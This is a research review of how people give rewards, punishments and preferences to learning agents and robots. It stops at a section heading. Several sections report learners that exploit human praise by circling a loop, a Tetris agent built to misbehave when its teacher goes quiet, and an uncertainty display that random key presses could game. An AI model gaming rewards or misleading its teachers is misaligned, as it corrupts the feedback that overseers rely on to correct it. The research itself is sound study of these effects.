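The kitchen contains flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. The cook, Sophie, can turn, pick things up, put them down and use one thing on another. The task is to mix the batter, fill the tray and put it in the oven. The game has about 10,000 states, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt with a reward of −1.

Players could use the mouse to send Sophie a reward between −1 and 1 at any time, but they couldn't tell her what to do. They could also click on an object to show that the reward was about that object. The learning algorithm, ordinary Q-learning, ignored which object they clicked. The researchers had added this option only to find out what people were trying to communicate.

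All but one of the players taught Sophie the task, but many of their messages weren't about past actions. Eight players aimed fewer than half of their object messages at the last object Sophie had used. As a stricter test, the researchers counted praise for an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf in front of Sophie. Because an empty bowl on the shelf isn't progress on the task, they took this praise to mean "use that next". Fifteen of the 18 players gave it, although the instructions had described the messages as feedback.

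Q-learning applies such a message to the wrong action. Suppose Sophie has just turned to face the shelf, and the player sends +1 for the bowl. With the game's step size of 0.3, the value of turning towards the shelf rises from 0 to 0.3, while the value of picking up the bowl stays at 0. If Sophie then picks up the spoon, the player may conclude that the agent ignored the advice. TAMER would have the same problem, because it also treats feedback as a judgment of an earlier action.

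In another paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) therefore changed the agent so that players could also guide its next action. They tested the new version with people and reported significant improvements on several measures of learning. A simulated teacher could have shown that recommending an action helps an agent more than judging one, but the researchers had to watch people to discover that players wanted to recommend actions and were already trying to do so with a signal that the algorithm couldn't interpret.

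Knox and colleagues describe another experiment that supports the same conclusion. People taught what they believed was a learning agent, and could give it feedback, demonstrate, explain concepts with examples or test its skills. Nobody taught by feedback alone, and 58% of those who used feedback gave it only after testing the agent.

### More praise than punishment

On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards in Sophie's Kitchen were positive. Most players already leaned towards praise in the first quarter of training, well before the agent, Sophie, was behaving correctly, so the praise was not just a response to her improvement.

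Thomaz and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Players may have wanted to encourage the agent, and several said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from praise. Or they may have given up on punishment because it seemed to have no effect, since a Q-learning agent doesn't visibly react to it. An agent might avoid this problem by responding in a way the player can see, such as putting down the eggs it has just picked up. In later versions of the game, agents that interpreted praise and punishment differently learned more efficiently.

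Players also gave more feedback as training went on, although the researchers had expected them to lose interest. They sent an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and by the third quarter many were sending about one for every action. In interviews, they said they had realised that their feedback was helping even when Sophie didn't respond immediately. Many had also tried the object messages early on but stopped once they correctly worked out that clicking on an object made no difference. The increase in feedback over time is poorly suited to Q-learning, which benefits more from early rewards than from late ones.

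These percentages are rough because there were only 18 players. A software fault interrupted four sessions, so some of the analysis covers only 13 people. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page reports that players' strategies greatly affected training time, so an average may not describe any particular teacher well.

The preference for praise appeared again in 2012, when Knox and colleagues ran two experiments in which students trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. In every group, the average praise per move was stronger than the average punishment. Whether feedback increases over time seems to depend more on the task and the teacher. In a later Tetris study, people who saw only the game gave less and less feedback as training continued.

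### Does it matter whether people think they are teaching?

The players in Sophie's Kitchen said they gave more feedback once they believed it was working. If so, people who don't know that an agent is learning from them might give less feedback, or worse feedback. In their first Tetris experiment, Knox and colleagues told 27 students that they were training an agent and another 30 that they were critiquing a recording of one, but the agent learned from both groups.

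Most of the researchers expected the teachers to stop giving feedback once the agent was playing reasonably well, which would have made the critics more useful. Another prediction was that the teachers would pay closer attention and train better agents. Neither prediction came true. Over 720 moves, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how well their agents played, and a further analysis favoured "no difference" by more than four to one.

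This result is encouraging for researchers who would rather show people recordings, but the experiment tested only the effect of what people believed. The critics didn't know that the agent they watched was responding to their key presses. A real recording would not have responded, so the experiment can't show whether people would judge one the same way.

The instructions may also have hidden a difference between the groups. Both gave feedback very often, perhaps because the researchers had told them to press a key if the agent made a good or bad move. In the next experiment, the researchers asked people to reward or punish the agent if they felt it was necessary, and people gave less feedback. Although this compares two separate experiments, it suggests that a small change of wording can matter more than telling people they are teachers.

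### An agent that misbehaves when ignored

Knox and colleagues then tried to get people to give more feedback. They reasoned that a badly behaved pupil gets attention, so an agent might benefit from playing worse whenever its teacher stopped giving feedback. The extra feedback would give the agent more examples to learn from.

The agent ranked all the possible places for the next Tetris piece, then picked from five of them, ranging from the best to the worst. The less feedback it had received recently, the more likely it was to pick a bad one. Its measure of recent feedback changed very quickly, falling from 100% to 20% if a teacher who had responded to every piece missed one.

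Thirty people taught this agent, which misbehaved when its own teacher gave no feedback. Another 30 taught an agent that misbehaved just as much, but at times when a different teacher had given no feedback, and 19 taught an agent that always made the move it rated highest.

The plan didn't work, as the groups in the full sample did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. The agents that always made their best move learned significantly better than both kinds of misbehaving agent.

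There was a hint of the expected effect among people who trained their agents well. Misbehaviour is hard to notice in an agent that plays badly anyway, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only those teachers whose agents regularly cleared more than ten lines per game. Among them, the ten people whose agents reacted to their silences gave feedback more often than the 16 whose agents always made their best move, but the difference fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p < 0.1 rather than p < 0.05).

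That is weak evidence, because the groups were small and the researchers had selected people by how well they taught. But the paper's introduction presents the increase in feedback as a finding, and a later paper that Knox co-wrote repeats it without mentioning the full sample. It is safer to conclude that misbehaviour made agents learn less, and may or may not have led good teachers to give more feedback.

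Knox and colleagues offer two explanations for the poorer learning. Feedback on bad moves may have taught the agent to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, which helps little in choosing among the best few. Alternatively, the misbehaviour may have frustrated people and made their feedback worse. They suggest having a fixed program, which can't get frustrated, judge the same moves. If agents trained on the program's judgements also learned less from the misbehaving agents' moves, the moves would be at least part of the problem.

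### Showing the teacher a graph

A less annoying way to keep teachers involved is to show them how the agent is doing. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues put a bar graph above the Tetris board. One group's graph showed how many lines the agent had cleared in each game, another's showed how uncertain the agent was about each move, and a third group saw no graph. People trained their agents online, as often as they liked, for seven days.

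The table covers the 51 people in the 2013 analysis. It gives training time and feedback as multiples of the averages for the group without a graph.

| Graph | People | Training time | Feedback | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 927 |
| Agent's performance | 16 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1,242 |
| Agent's uncertainty | 19 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 645 |

Both graphs led people to train for longer and give more feedback. The people who gave the most feedback also had the worst agents, and the way the researchers calculated uncertainty may explain why. They measured how different the current position was from the three most similar positions that had already received feedback:

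uncertainty = 0.55 d₁ + 0.30 d₂ + 0.15 d₃

Suppose the three distances are 2, 4 and 6, so the uncertainty is 3.2. If the teacher presses a key, the current position joins the list at a distance of 0. The three smallest distances are now 0, 2 and 4, and the uncertainty drops to 1.2. It drops by the same amount whether the teacher presses "good" or "bad", and whether or not the judgement is correct. A teacher could therefore shrink the bar by pressing keys at random.

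Li and colleagues sum this up with the management saying "you get what you measure". To see where the extra feedback went, they plotted the positions that people had judged. People who saw the performance graph came to concentrate on a narrow range of positions, while those who saw the uncertainty graph gave feedback on a much wider range, including some positions where feedback probably taught the agent little. *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, a longer account of the study by Li, Whiteson and colleagues, adds a simulation of teachers who give poor feedback to lower the uncertainty. The simulation supports the idea that the uncertainty graph could have distracted people.

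The evidence is fairly good about engagement but not about learning. Both papers conclude that the performance graph improved the agents and the uncertainty graph made them worse, but neither group's final score differed significantly from the no-graph group's (p = 0.27 and 0.24), so the differences could easily be due to chance. The study does show that the amount of feedback is a poor measure of a teaching interface, because a graph can multiply it by almost five without any sign of better learning.

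### Praise as a message

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked the more basic question of what rewards and punishments are for. A dog owner who hands out a biscuit may be giving the dog an incentive to earn more, or telling it that it has done the right thing. The two uses often look the same, but they differ when the dog can keep earning biscuits by going in circles.

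Their experiments used a three-by-three grid. The dog starts in the bottom left corner, and the house is in the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four squares are garden, which the dog should avoid. The correct route is up, up, right, right.

Suppose the owner gives +1 for every right move and −1 for every wrong one, and the dog discounts later rewards by 0.95 per move. Going straight home earns

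1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ ≈ 3.7

The dog could instead go up twice and right once, then down into the garden, down again, and left to the starting square. The first three moves are correct, the next two are wrong, and the last is correct because it leaves the garden, so each lap brings four rewards and two punishments. Repeating the loop forever is worth about 7.4, twice as much as going home.

This owner punishes each wrong move as strongly as they praise each right one, but the loop still yields a net reward because it contains twice as many right moves as wrong ones. The owner could remove that net reward by rewarding only the last step into the house, or by punishing steps into the garden much more heavily.

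A learner that treats praise as a message doesn't have this problem. It starts with all 2,592 policies the owner might have in mind, one for each way of choosing a move on each of the eight squares outside the house. If the learner trusts the owner completely, praise for the first step up rules out half of them. Praise for the next three steps leaves 72, all of which take the dog home along the path. The learner has nothing to gain from further praise, so it has no reason to go round the loop.

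### Do people create loops?

In their first experiment, Ho and colleagues showed 24 different dogs, each making a single move on the grid, to 39 people on Mechanical Turk. People responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. The researchers also asked which combinations a dog would accept, for instance whether it would prefer two scoldings and three praises to nothing at all. They used the answers to identify loops that, according to the participant, a dog would find worthwhile.

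Of the 39 people, 36 created at least one such loop. The six moves in the example earned a total of 1.20 on average. Responses to all 24 moves averaged −0.03, almost exactly neutral, so general generosity doesn't explain the loops. The results were similar for another 80 people, who used either only physical rewards and punishments, such as a rub or a tap, or only words. In one group 36 of 40 people created loops, and in the other 35 of 40 did.

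People didn't all give feedback in the same way, however. About 15 of the 39 praised right moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 praised almost any step onto the path, even a step backwards. They may have planned to teach the dog to stay on the path first and which direction to go later. TAMER would avoid the loop with either group, but it couldn't learn which direction is better from a teacher who praises steps forwards and backwards equally.

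Ho and colleagues also had people train one dog over several "days", because judging single moves by different dogs isn't much like teaching. The dog followed a script and got better whatever people did. On the last day, after two perfect days, it walked round the loop. The 37 people in this experiment gave it an average total of 0.67 for doing so, which means the loop still earned the dog a net reward.

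The result was weaker when the dog had behaved perfectly for seven days. The average total for the loop fell to 0.19, which was not significantly different from 0. Ho and colleagues still count this experiment in favour of their view, because people went on praising the right moves, at an average of 0.43. But people also gradually withdrew some of their praise, in line with the assumption behind COACH, so the results fall somewhere between the two theories. A longer experiment might have removed the loop altogether.

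### Do people adjust when the dog exploits them?

Knox and Stone's work on far-sighted agents left open whether people would change their feedback if they saw an agent going in circles. Ho and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 180 people each. People trained either a learner that tried to maximise its total reward or one that treated feedback as a message, and the learner changed its behaviour after every response. Training consisted of ten days of up to ten moves each.

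People taught both kinds of learner to stay on the path, but they were much better at getting the message-reading learners all the way to the house. The reward-maximising learners often stayed on the path to collect praise. In the first of these experiments, people had the most trouble with learners that could plan ahead, because these were better at finding ways to collect praise.

People could have kept learners from exploiting praise by praising the intermediate steps less. They did praise less over time, but they didn't reduce it more for the learners that were exploiting it. In the first experiment, they gave slightly more praise to the learners that could plan ahead.

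People in the experiments rarely found a good teaching strategy, though one existed. A simulated teacher punished steps backwards or into the garden and gave a large reward for reaching the house by the path. It taught every type of learner within the same ten days, including those that treated feedback as a message.

The third experiment replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet, and people again had more success with the learners that treated feedback as a message. But all the participants knew their pupil was virtual. A real dog gets tired or full and may want to go home anyway, so an owner who praises every step may never create a lasting loop. People may have brought habits that work well with animals and children to a pupil that only maximized praise. A hundred moves may also be too few for people to work out what is going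 wrong.

An algorithm that adds up human praise over a long future relies on people to balance their rewards carefully, and most people in these experiments didn't. Designers can more safely assume that feedback is evidence about the right action, as TAMER and the algorithms of Loftin and colleagues do. These algorithms still have to handle feedback from people who praise what they want to happen next, or any step along the path.

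### What do people compare when they choose between clips?

Preferences raise a similar question, because a person who chooses between two clips may be judging what the agent earned or how well it acted. The Bradley-Terry model, as most researchers use it, assumes that people compare the total reward in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond to *regret*, which measures how much worse the behaviour was than the best possible. When every action has a predictable result, the regret of a clip is

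regret = V\*(start) − [ total reward in the clip + V\*(end) ]

V\* is the return that the best policy would get from a given state. If every move in the maze gives a reward of −1, with no discounting, and both clips start ten moves from the goal, then V\* at the start of each clip is −10.

| | Two moves towards the goal | Two moves away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward in the clip | −2 | −2 |
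| Best return from the last square | −8 | −12 |
| Regret | −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0 | −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4 |

The totals are equal, so the usual model predicts that people will choose at random. A regret-based model predicts that 98% of choices will favour the clip in which the agent heads for the goal.

When outcomes depend on chance, the definition also removes the effect of luck. The regret of each action becomes V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a), the difference between the best expected return and the expected return after taking that action. Buying a lottery ticket therefore counts as a poor decision even in a clip where the ticket wins. Regret also differs from the advantage that COACH uses, because it compares an action with the best policy rather than the agent's current one.

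To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught Mechanical Turk workers a game in which a van makes deliveries on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move had a small cost that depended on the road. Participants drove the van themselves before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers designed the game so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was usually hard to work out. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

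Some pairs of clips had the same difference in total reward, so the totals couldn't explain why people preferred the first clip in some of these pairs and the second in others. People's choices in these pairs still depended on whether the van ended up in a better or worse position than it started in, with a correlation of about 0.3. The regret model predicted people's choices better than the total-reward model, and it led to reward functions that produced better driving.

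With the first set of comparisons, the total-reward model produced policies that were worse than choosing moves at random. The researchers collected a second set solely to improve its results, but the regret model still performed better.

Part of the problem is mathematical and would remain even if people did compare totals. If every move in the maze had a reward of 1 instead of −1, the two clips in the table would both total 2, and the model would again predict random choices. Adding the same amount to every move's reward never changes the difference between the totals of two clips of equal length, so an algorithm can't learn from those totals whether moves are good or bad in themselves. But the best policy goes straight to the goal if each move has a reward of −1 and never goes there if the reward is 1. Because the added amount changes which moves are best, it also changes regret.

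*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) follows up the 2022 study and examines what happens when people choose between clips by regret but the algorithm assumes they compare total rewards. The algorithm then treats a judgement of each decision as if it were a reward. Ho and colleagues found much the same mismatch between people and learners when people gave feedback on single moves.

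The evidence for regret comes from one game, whose participants had learned exactly what each event was worth. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions. This is reasonable when they are judging a delivery van, but they may not be able to tell which of two robot arms is making better use of its joints. They might then judge the results instead.

Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the experimenter asks the question. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) builds on this idea by proposing training and interfaces that lead people to choose as the algorithm assumes they do, whether by total reward or by regret. This could make preferences more useful to an algorithm, but it also makes it harder to tell which model describes people in general, because each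 study's instructions and practice may have influenced its result.

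## What do teachers believe about the agent, and can they be helped to teach better?

People choose feedback based on how they think the agent learns. A teacher who thinks one correction is enough gives it once, and one who thinks the agent takes hints may praise an empty bowl as a hint to use it, as players did in Sophie's Kitchen. If the agent learns differently, feedback that seems sensible to the teacher can teach it the wrong behavior.

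### A scolding that backfires

In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), people trained virtual dogs in a garden of four tiles in a row. The door to the dog's home was at the right-hand end, so the dog had to learn to walk right from every tile. After each step, the teacher set a slider between −1 and 1. Four of the six kinds of dog used Q-learning with a step size α of 0.9, so each new signal almost replaced the previously stored value.

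Suppose all the dog's values are 0 and it steps right from the leftmost tile onto the second. The teacher gives it +1, and the value of that step becomes 0.9. The dog then steps back to the left, and the teacher scolds it with −0.5. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the value of stepping left from the second tile becomes

0.9 × (−0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.28

Stepping right from the second tile is still worth 0, so the dog now prefers to step left, which is what the teacher scolded it for. The algorithm counts the praise the dog can earn by stepping right again afterwards, which outweighs the scolding. If γ were 0, stepping left would be worth −0.45 and the dog would go right next time. A scolding of −1 would have worked in either case, but a teacher who doesn't know how the dog learns has no reason to think −0.5 is too mild.

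### Which dogs could people teach?

The dog starts on the tile next to the door, which makes the task harder than it looks. If the teacher only praises it for going home, it never visits the other tiles. The best lesson is to first drive the dog away from home, with as little reward and punishment as possible, and then teach it to go right from each tile on the way back. A program given the details of how the dog learned needed 11 steps on average.

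Chuang and colleagues prove that such a program can teach all of these Q-learning dogs equally fast, whatever their α and γ, because it can always pick a reward that puts the dog's actions in any desired order. They reason that if people teach some dogs better than others, the dogs they teach better must be closer to the learner people assume.

They recruited 791 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed data from 749. Each person taught up to three dogs of one kind, with a limit of 40 steps per dog. Everyone could see the dog's current preferences. About half also saw a preview of how those preferences would change as they moved the slider.

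| How the dog learns | Dogs taught successfully, with preview | Without preview |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, γ = 0 | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.1 | 47.1% | 46.5% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.45 | 36.9% | 35.2% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.9 | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Adds up all feedback on each action | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| Averages all feedback on each action | 26.7% | 26.3% |

People did best with the dog that ignored the future and responded almost entirely to the latest signal. Chuang and colleagues conclude that people assume the student is predictable and can be steered one step at a time. The preview made no significant difference to the success rate, but it shortened successful lessons a little, for example from 25.2 steps to 22.0 with γ = 0.9.

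The last two rows are surprising because these dogs treat feedback as a message about the right action, and people in the experiments by Ho and colleagues taught that kind of learner better. This may be because the lesson has to be undone halfway through. A dog that has collected two points for going left from a tile needs more than two points of feedback in the other direction to switch, whereas a dog with α = 0.9 can switch after one signal. A short memory may therefore have mattered as much as a lack of foresight.

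The proof also allows rewards of any size, but the participants' slider only ran from −1 to 1. If a dog with γ = 0.9 builds up a large value for going the wrong way, a single punishment of −1 may not cancel it. Some of the difference between the dogs could therefore come from the slider's limits rather than from people's assumptions.

People adjusted to the dog as it learned. When the researchers gave simulated dogs each participant's feedback in a shuffled order, 1,000 times per participant, none of the dogs learned the task.

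### What people see when an agent learns

Chuang and colleagues inferred people's assumptions from their teaching. *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) asked people directly and didn't let them teach. Someone who has just scolded a robot expects it to react, and may see a reaction in whatever it does next. The scolding also changes what the robot does, which makes it hard to separate what teachers understand from what they caused.

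Nine people first thought aloud while watching a Q-learning agent learn to cross a frozen lake. The researchers sorted their comments into four themes, then ran a larger study with 34 people recruited through Prolific. These participants imagined they were teachers and watched six clips from early, middle and late in training. Three clips showed a robot learning to clean a room without breaking vases, and the other three showed a robot arm learning to push a box of medicine across a table. Participants gave 816 answers about the four themes, and the researchers divided each theme into four kinds of inference.

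| Theme | What people inferred |
|---|---|
| Goals | Completing the task, doing it well, learning about the surroundings, or no goal |
| Knowledge | What the task requires, how to do it, what is in the room or on the table, or nothing |
| Decisions | At random, from experience, from expected results, or no real decisions |
| Learning | By exploring, from feedback, by reasoning, or not at all |

People judged progress fairly well. Their estimates of how much each robot had learned rose from clip to clip, and they correctly saw which robot was ahead early on and which was ahead later. Their explanations were less reliable. One person thought the cleaning robot had "split the room into four quadrants", but it had only a table of action values and no map. Another thought it had learned what furniture was. When a Q-learning agent breaks a vase, it learns only about that move from that square,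 and has to learn separately about reaching the vase from another side. A teacher who thought the robot understood furniture might stop correcting it too early.

The evidence for the four themes is weaker than it might seem from the number of answers. The larger study asked specifically about goals, knowledge, decisions and learning, so people were bound to mention them. One researcher did most of the sorting, and nobody measured whether a second would have sorted the answers the same way. The study also doesn't show how these beliefs affect teaching, because its participants did no teaching.

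When teachers can ask the agent questions, they check their beliefs about it. Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan (2021), in *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning*, had ten people teach a simulated robot to build walls from coloured blocks. A researcher openly played the robot, following a script in which it learned each idea from one example. One teacher built a wall and asked, "Is this a wall?" The same teacher later showed the robot a blue wall, scattered the blocks, and told it that this was not a blue wall. Teachers who have only "good" and "bad" buttons can't ask such questions and have to guess from the agent's behaviour what it has learned.

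### Coaches, engineers and designers

After each clip, the 34 people in the larger study also described how they would help the robot learn. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) used these 204 answers in *Teaching is a Process* to develop TOSS (triggers, objectives, signals and strategies), a model of how people decide what to do as teachers.

A trigger is robot behaviour that makes the teacher want to step in. People considered whether a fault was a habit or a one-off, and whether it was poor for that stage of training or simply wrong. Good behaviour could also be a trigger. The objective is what the teacher wants to achieve, such as getting the robot to move more slowly, break fewer vases or learn where the dirt is. The signal is how the teacher communicates this. It can be praise or criticism, a correction, a demonstration, a piece of information, or deliberate silence to see whether the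 robot can manage alone.

The strategy is the teacher's overall approach. Some teachers acted as coaches, responding to what the robot did. Others thought like engineers and wanted to change the robot, for instance by giving it a hand that could grip the medicine. Others thought like designers and wanted to change the task, such as by removing some of the vases. A few preferred to leave the robot alone, either to let it explore or because it had already mastered the task.

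Most teaching interfaces accept only coaching on the agent's behavior. A teacher who thinks a robot arm needs a better hand has no way to say so, and may keep pressing "bad" even though the robot can't do any better. The algorithm would treat each press as evidence about the robot's last move.

Hilpert and colleagues argue that live teaching hides people's natural approach, because teachers have to work around the robot's flaws. But their participants never had to teach. Suggesting a new hand is easy in a questionnaire, and someone facing a live robot might never think of it. The researchers describe their results as exploratory and call for studies with live robots. They also hope that TOSS will lead to more realistic simulated teachers, but programming one would require knowing how often a given behaviour leads to a given response, which the model doesn't specify.

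### When does the agent seem to learn?

Teachers can also be wrong about when an agent learns. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, propose a scale with four main levels: the robot never learns from the teaching, learns once after the session ends, learns at intervals during it, or learns continuously. They place each system on the scale twice, once for when it actually learns and once for when it appears to. They applied the scale to 20 published studies and recruited no participants of their own.

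In some of these studies, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but people still exaggerated their movements and changed their timing in response to cues such as the robot's gaze. In another study, the robot learned only after the session but moved to a new position between demonstrations, so it seemed to be learning throughout. People who taught this robot cared more about giving varied demonstrations than people whose robot stayed still, and their robot learned better.

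A false belief can therefore improve teaching, at least for one session. It can also waste people's effort, since nothing they did for the scripted robots had any lasting effect. Dallas and colleagues recommend that a robot's cues match its actual learning unless the designer wants to mislead the teacher. However, they relied on published descriptions to judge what teachers could see, and did not ask the teachers what they believed. The 20 studies also used different robots and tasks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of learning more often.

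### Training people to give rewards

One way to help is to train the teacher. If researchers know exactly how an agent learns, they can calculate the ideal feedback for a practice task and show people how far theirs is from it. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, tried this with a robot arm that had to reach a target. People saw the arm's position and a proposed movement, and used a slider to set a reward. They did this eight times, the minimum the learning algorithm needed. With distances in millimetres, the ideal reward was

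reward = −0.01 × (distance from target² + length of movement²)

This formula doesn't include the direction of the movement. If the arm is 50 mm from the target, a 30 mm movement should get −34 whether it goes towards the target or away from it. The algorithm adds up future rewards, so it can learn that getting closer leads to higher rewards later. Most people would want to give the movement towards the target a higher reward now as well, but that would count the same benefit twice.

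Ten of the study's 20 participants practised with the ideal reward displayed below their own, in exercises that mostly changed one thing at a time, such as the distance from the target. The other ten did the same exercises without seeing the ideal reward. After practice, the guided group's rewards were 83% closer to the ideal, and the robot's error fell by 89%. The unguided group didn't improve significantly.

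Everyone also taught a second skill, reaching a line instead of a point, before and after the practice. This test matters more because nobody needs a human teacher for a task whose ideal reward is already known. The guided group's rewards for the second skill were 64% closer to the ideal. The robot's error fell by 70%, but this could easily have been chance (p = 0.27). The paper's abstract nonetheless presents the drop as an effect of the training. Sun and colleagues suggest that several ways of reaching the line earn the same total reward, which makes the robot's error a less sensitive measure.

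Even the improvement in people's rewards is less certain than it looks. The reported p-values are smaller than any the test could produce from ten people, so the researchers probably counted each person's eight judgements as separate evidence. The new skill also resembled the old one, since its ideal reward again depended on distance and the size of the movement.

Studies of demonstrations have found similar results. *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021) reports that training 32 novices reduced the robot's error by up to 66.5%. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (Zhu, Sun and Howard, 2024) found average improvements of 79% on the skill people had practised and 64% on new ones. Training seems to work for simple movements, but extending it to complicated tasks will be difficult because researchers often can't calculate the ideal lesson.

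### A learner that models the teacher's beliefs

An agent can try to correct teachers' misunderstandings during the lesson instead of training them beforehand. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) tested this with a card game. A teacher has a secret rule for sorting cards into two bins, such as red cards in bin 1 and blue cards in bin 2, with green cards allowed in either. The rule can use colour, fill, number or shape, each of which has three values, so there are 24 possible rules. The teacher places one card at a time, and the learner responds with a statement about the rule.

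Many people would place only red and blue cards, because those seem to show the rule. But however many they place, three rules for bins 1 and 2 will still fit: red and blue, red and green, or green and blue. To rule out the last two, the teacher has to put one green card in each bin. A teacher who overlooks this may think the learner already knows the rule.

The learner keeps one estimate of which rules are possible and another of what the teacher thinks the learner has worked out. Psychologists call reasoning about what someone else thinks you believe *second-order theory of mind*. The learner also compares the teacher's choices with those of several model teachers, some of which have common biases, such as looking only at examples that fit the rule. When the two estimates differ enough, the learner tells the teacher which rule it thinks they are trying to teach and names another that is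 still possible.

The researchers recruited 35 people and analysed data from 30. Each participant taught three learners, in varying orders. Two of the learners had no model of the teacher's beliefs and made only ordinary statements about the rule. To make the comparison fair, the researchers let both sometimes make two statements at once. One did so whenever the model of the teacher would have triggered a comment, and the other at random times.

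After two statements, people chose significantly more informative cards with the learner that modelled their beliefs than with either of the others. They also rated its feedback as more useful (3.62, compared with 3.14 for each of the others). But they weren't significantly more confident about what it knew, and the lessons took about as long. There was weak evidence that they needed fewer cards. Many people said the three learners were equally easy to teach or they couldn't tell them apart.

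This is good evidence that such comments can improve a teacher's next choice. The careful design separates the effect of what the learner says from the effect of when it says it. The practical benefit was small, perhaps because most people could manage such a simple game anyway. In a harder task, teachers would have more to misunderstand, but their beliefs would also be harder for the learner to infer.

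### Explaining why the robot is asking

A robot can also tell people what it needs to learn. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee and focuses on keeping the mug away from a laptop. The demonstrations may show little about how far the mug should stay from people. The robot identifies this gap, selects pairs of clips that differ mainly in the mug's distance from people, and tells the person to focus on that distance when choosing between the clips.

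Twelve people tested this in simulation. Each answered ten questions on each of two tasks under four conditions: targeted or ordinary questions, each with or without an explanation. The researchers gave the robot the correct gap in every condition, so the study doesn't test whether the robot could find the gap itself.

Targeted questions and explanations each helped the robot recover the intended reward, and they worked best together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, clarified their purpose, and reduced the workload that people reported on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire. But explanations didn't significantly improve people's sense that they could express what the robot needed to learn, and people didn't clearly prefer having them.

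Some participants liked knowing what to concentrate on, but others felt constrained. One wasn't sure how much weight to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance all the features. The algorithm can't handle this balancing because, after an explanation, it treats the named feature as the only one that mattered. Suppose the named feature is the mug's distance from a person. If one clip keeps the mug further away but tilts it, and the teacher chooses the other clip so that the coffee won't spill, the robot would infer that the teacher wants the mug closer to the person.

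In simulations where the demonstrations missed only one feature, explanations helped at first, but performance declined as the robot asked more questions. The robot kept learning about that feature without learning how to balance it against the others.

### Can training distort what people want to say?

Training people to suit an algorithm could distort what they want to convey. This risk is clearest in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, in which Hatgis-Kessell, Knox, Booth and Stone used the delivery-van game again and tried to get people to choose between clips by either total reward or regret.

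In one experiment, 39 people saw the total reward of each clip, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. Nobody told them to use these numbers, but in both groups that saw one, choices moved significantly towards the number shown. Showing people these numbers wouldn't be possible in practice, because calculating either one requires the true reward.

The next experiment therefore taught ten people to work out the total reward themselves and another ten to work out the regret, while a third group of ten had no such training. Both kinds of training brought choices closer to the intended model, but only regret training helped the algorithm learn a reward that produced near-best driving more often than it did with the untrained group. Choices based on total reward led to comparatively poor driving, so people can choose as an algorithm assumes and still teach it badly.

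The training didn't always carry over to a new game. When people trained on the van game and then judged clips of a spaceship, those taught to compare totals still did so, but regret training had no significant effect. The people trained on regret reported more difficulty concentrating, and the researchers suspect they were tired. Just rewording the question also helped, but the effect was significant only for some models and settings.

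Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues respond to the concern about distortion by saying that their training is meant to change how people choose based on what they want, without changing what they want. They also cite evidence that people change their answers anyway when they think those answers will train a system. On this view, every interface influences people's choices, so designers may as well make that influence useful.

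There may be no neutral interface, but a particular influence could still be harmful. The experiments can't rule this out, because the researchers gave participants their goals as points for each event. Someone judging how a robot should behave in their own home may not have fixed values to apply, and training could change what they notice and care about. Merker and colleagues acknowledge a similar conflict between directing people's attention and letting them balance several aims. They suggest widening the robot's questions as it fills the gaps, but haven't tested this with people.

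The alternative is to change the agent. Chuang and colleagues favour this partly because not everyone has the time or background to learn how a machine works. In their study, reducing γ from 0.9 to 0 roughly doubled people's success rate without training them. But this removes the agent's ability to plan ahead, which some tasks require.

A direct way to test whether training distorts what people teach would be to let them choose their own goals, train only half of them to suit the algorithm, and later ask everyone whether the agent does what they wanted. People would need to judge the agent's behaviour without knowing which training had produced it. If training made the algorithm's predictions more accurate but left people less satisfied, it would have made them easier to model while distorting what they were trying to teach.

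## Does it matter who teaches, and in what form?

Taylor and colleagues hoped that studies with hundreds of participants would show which kinds of help are most useful and which ones teachers prefer to give. They also urged researchers to recruit people of different ages, genders and backgrounds, because a method that suits people in an AI laboratory may not suit anyone else. Most of the relevant studies have had between 8 and 50 participants, so they can detect large differences but will miss many smaller ones.

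### Ten minutes of feedback by mouse

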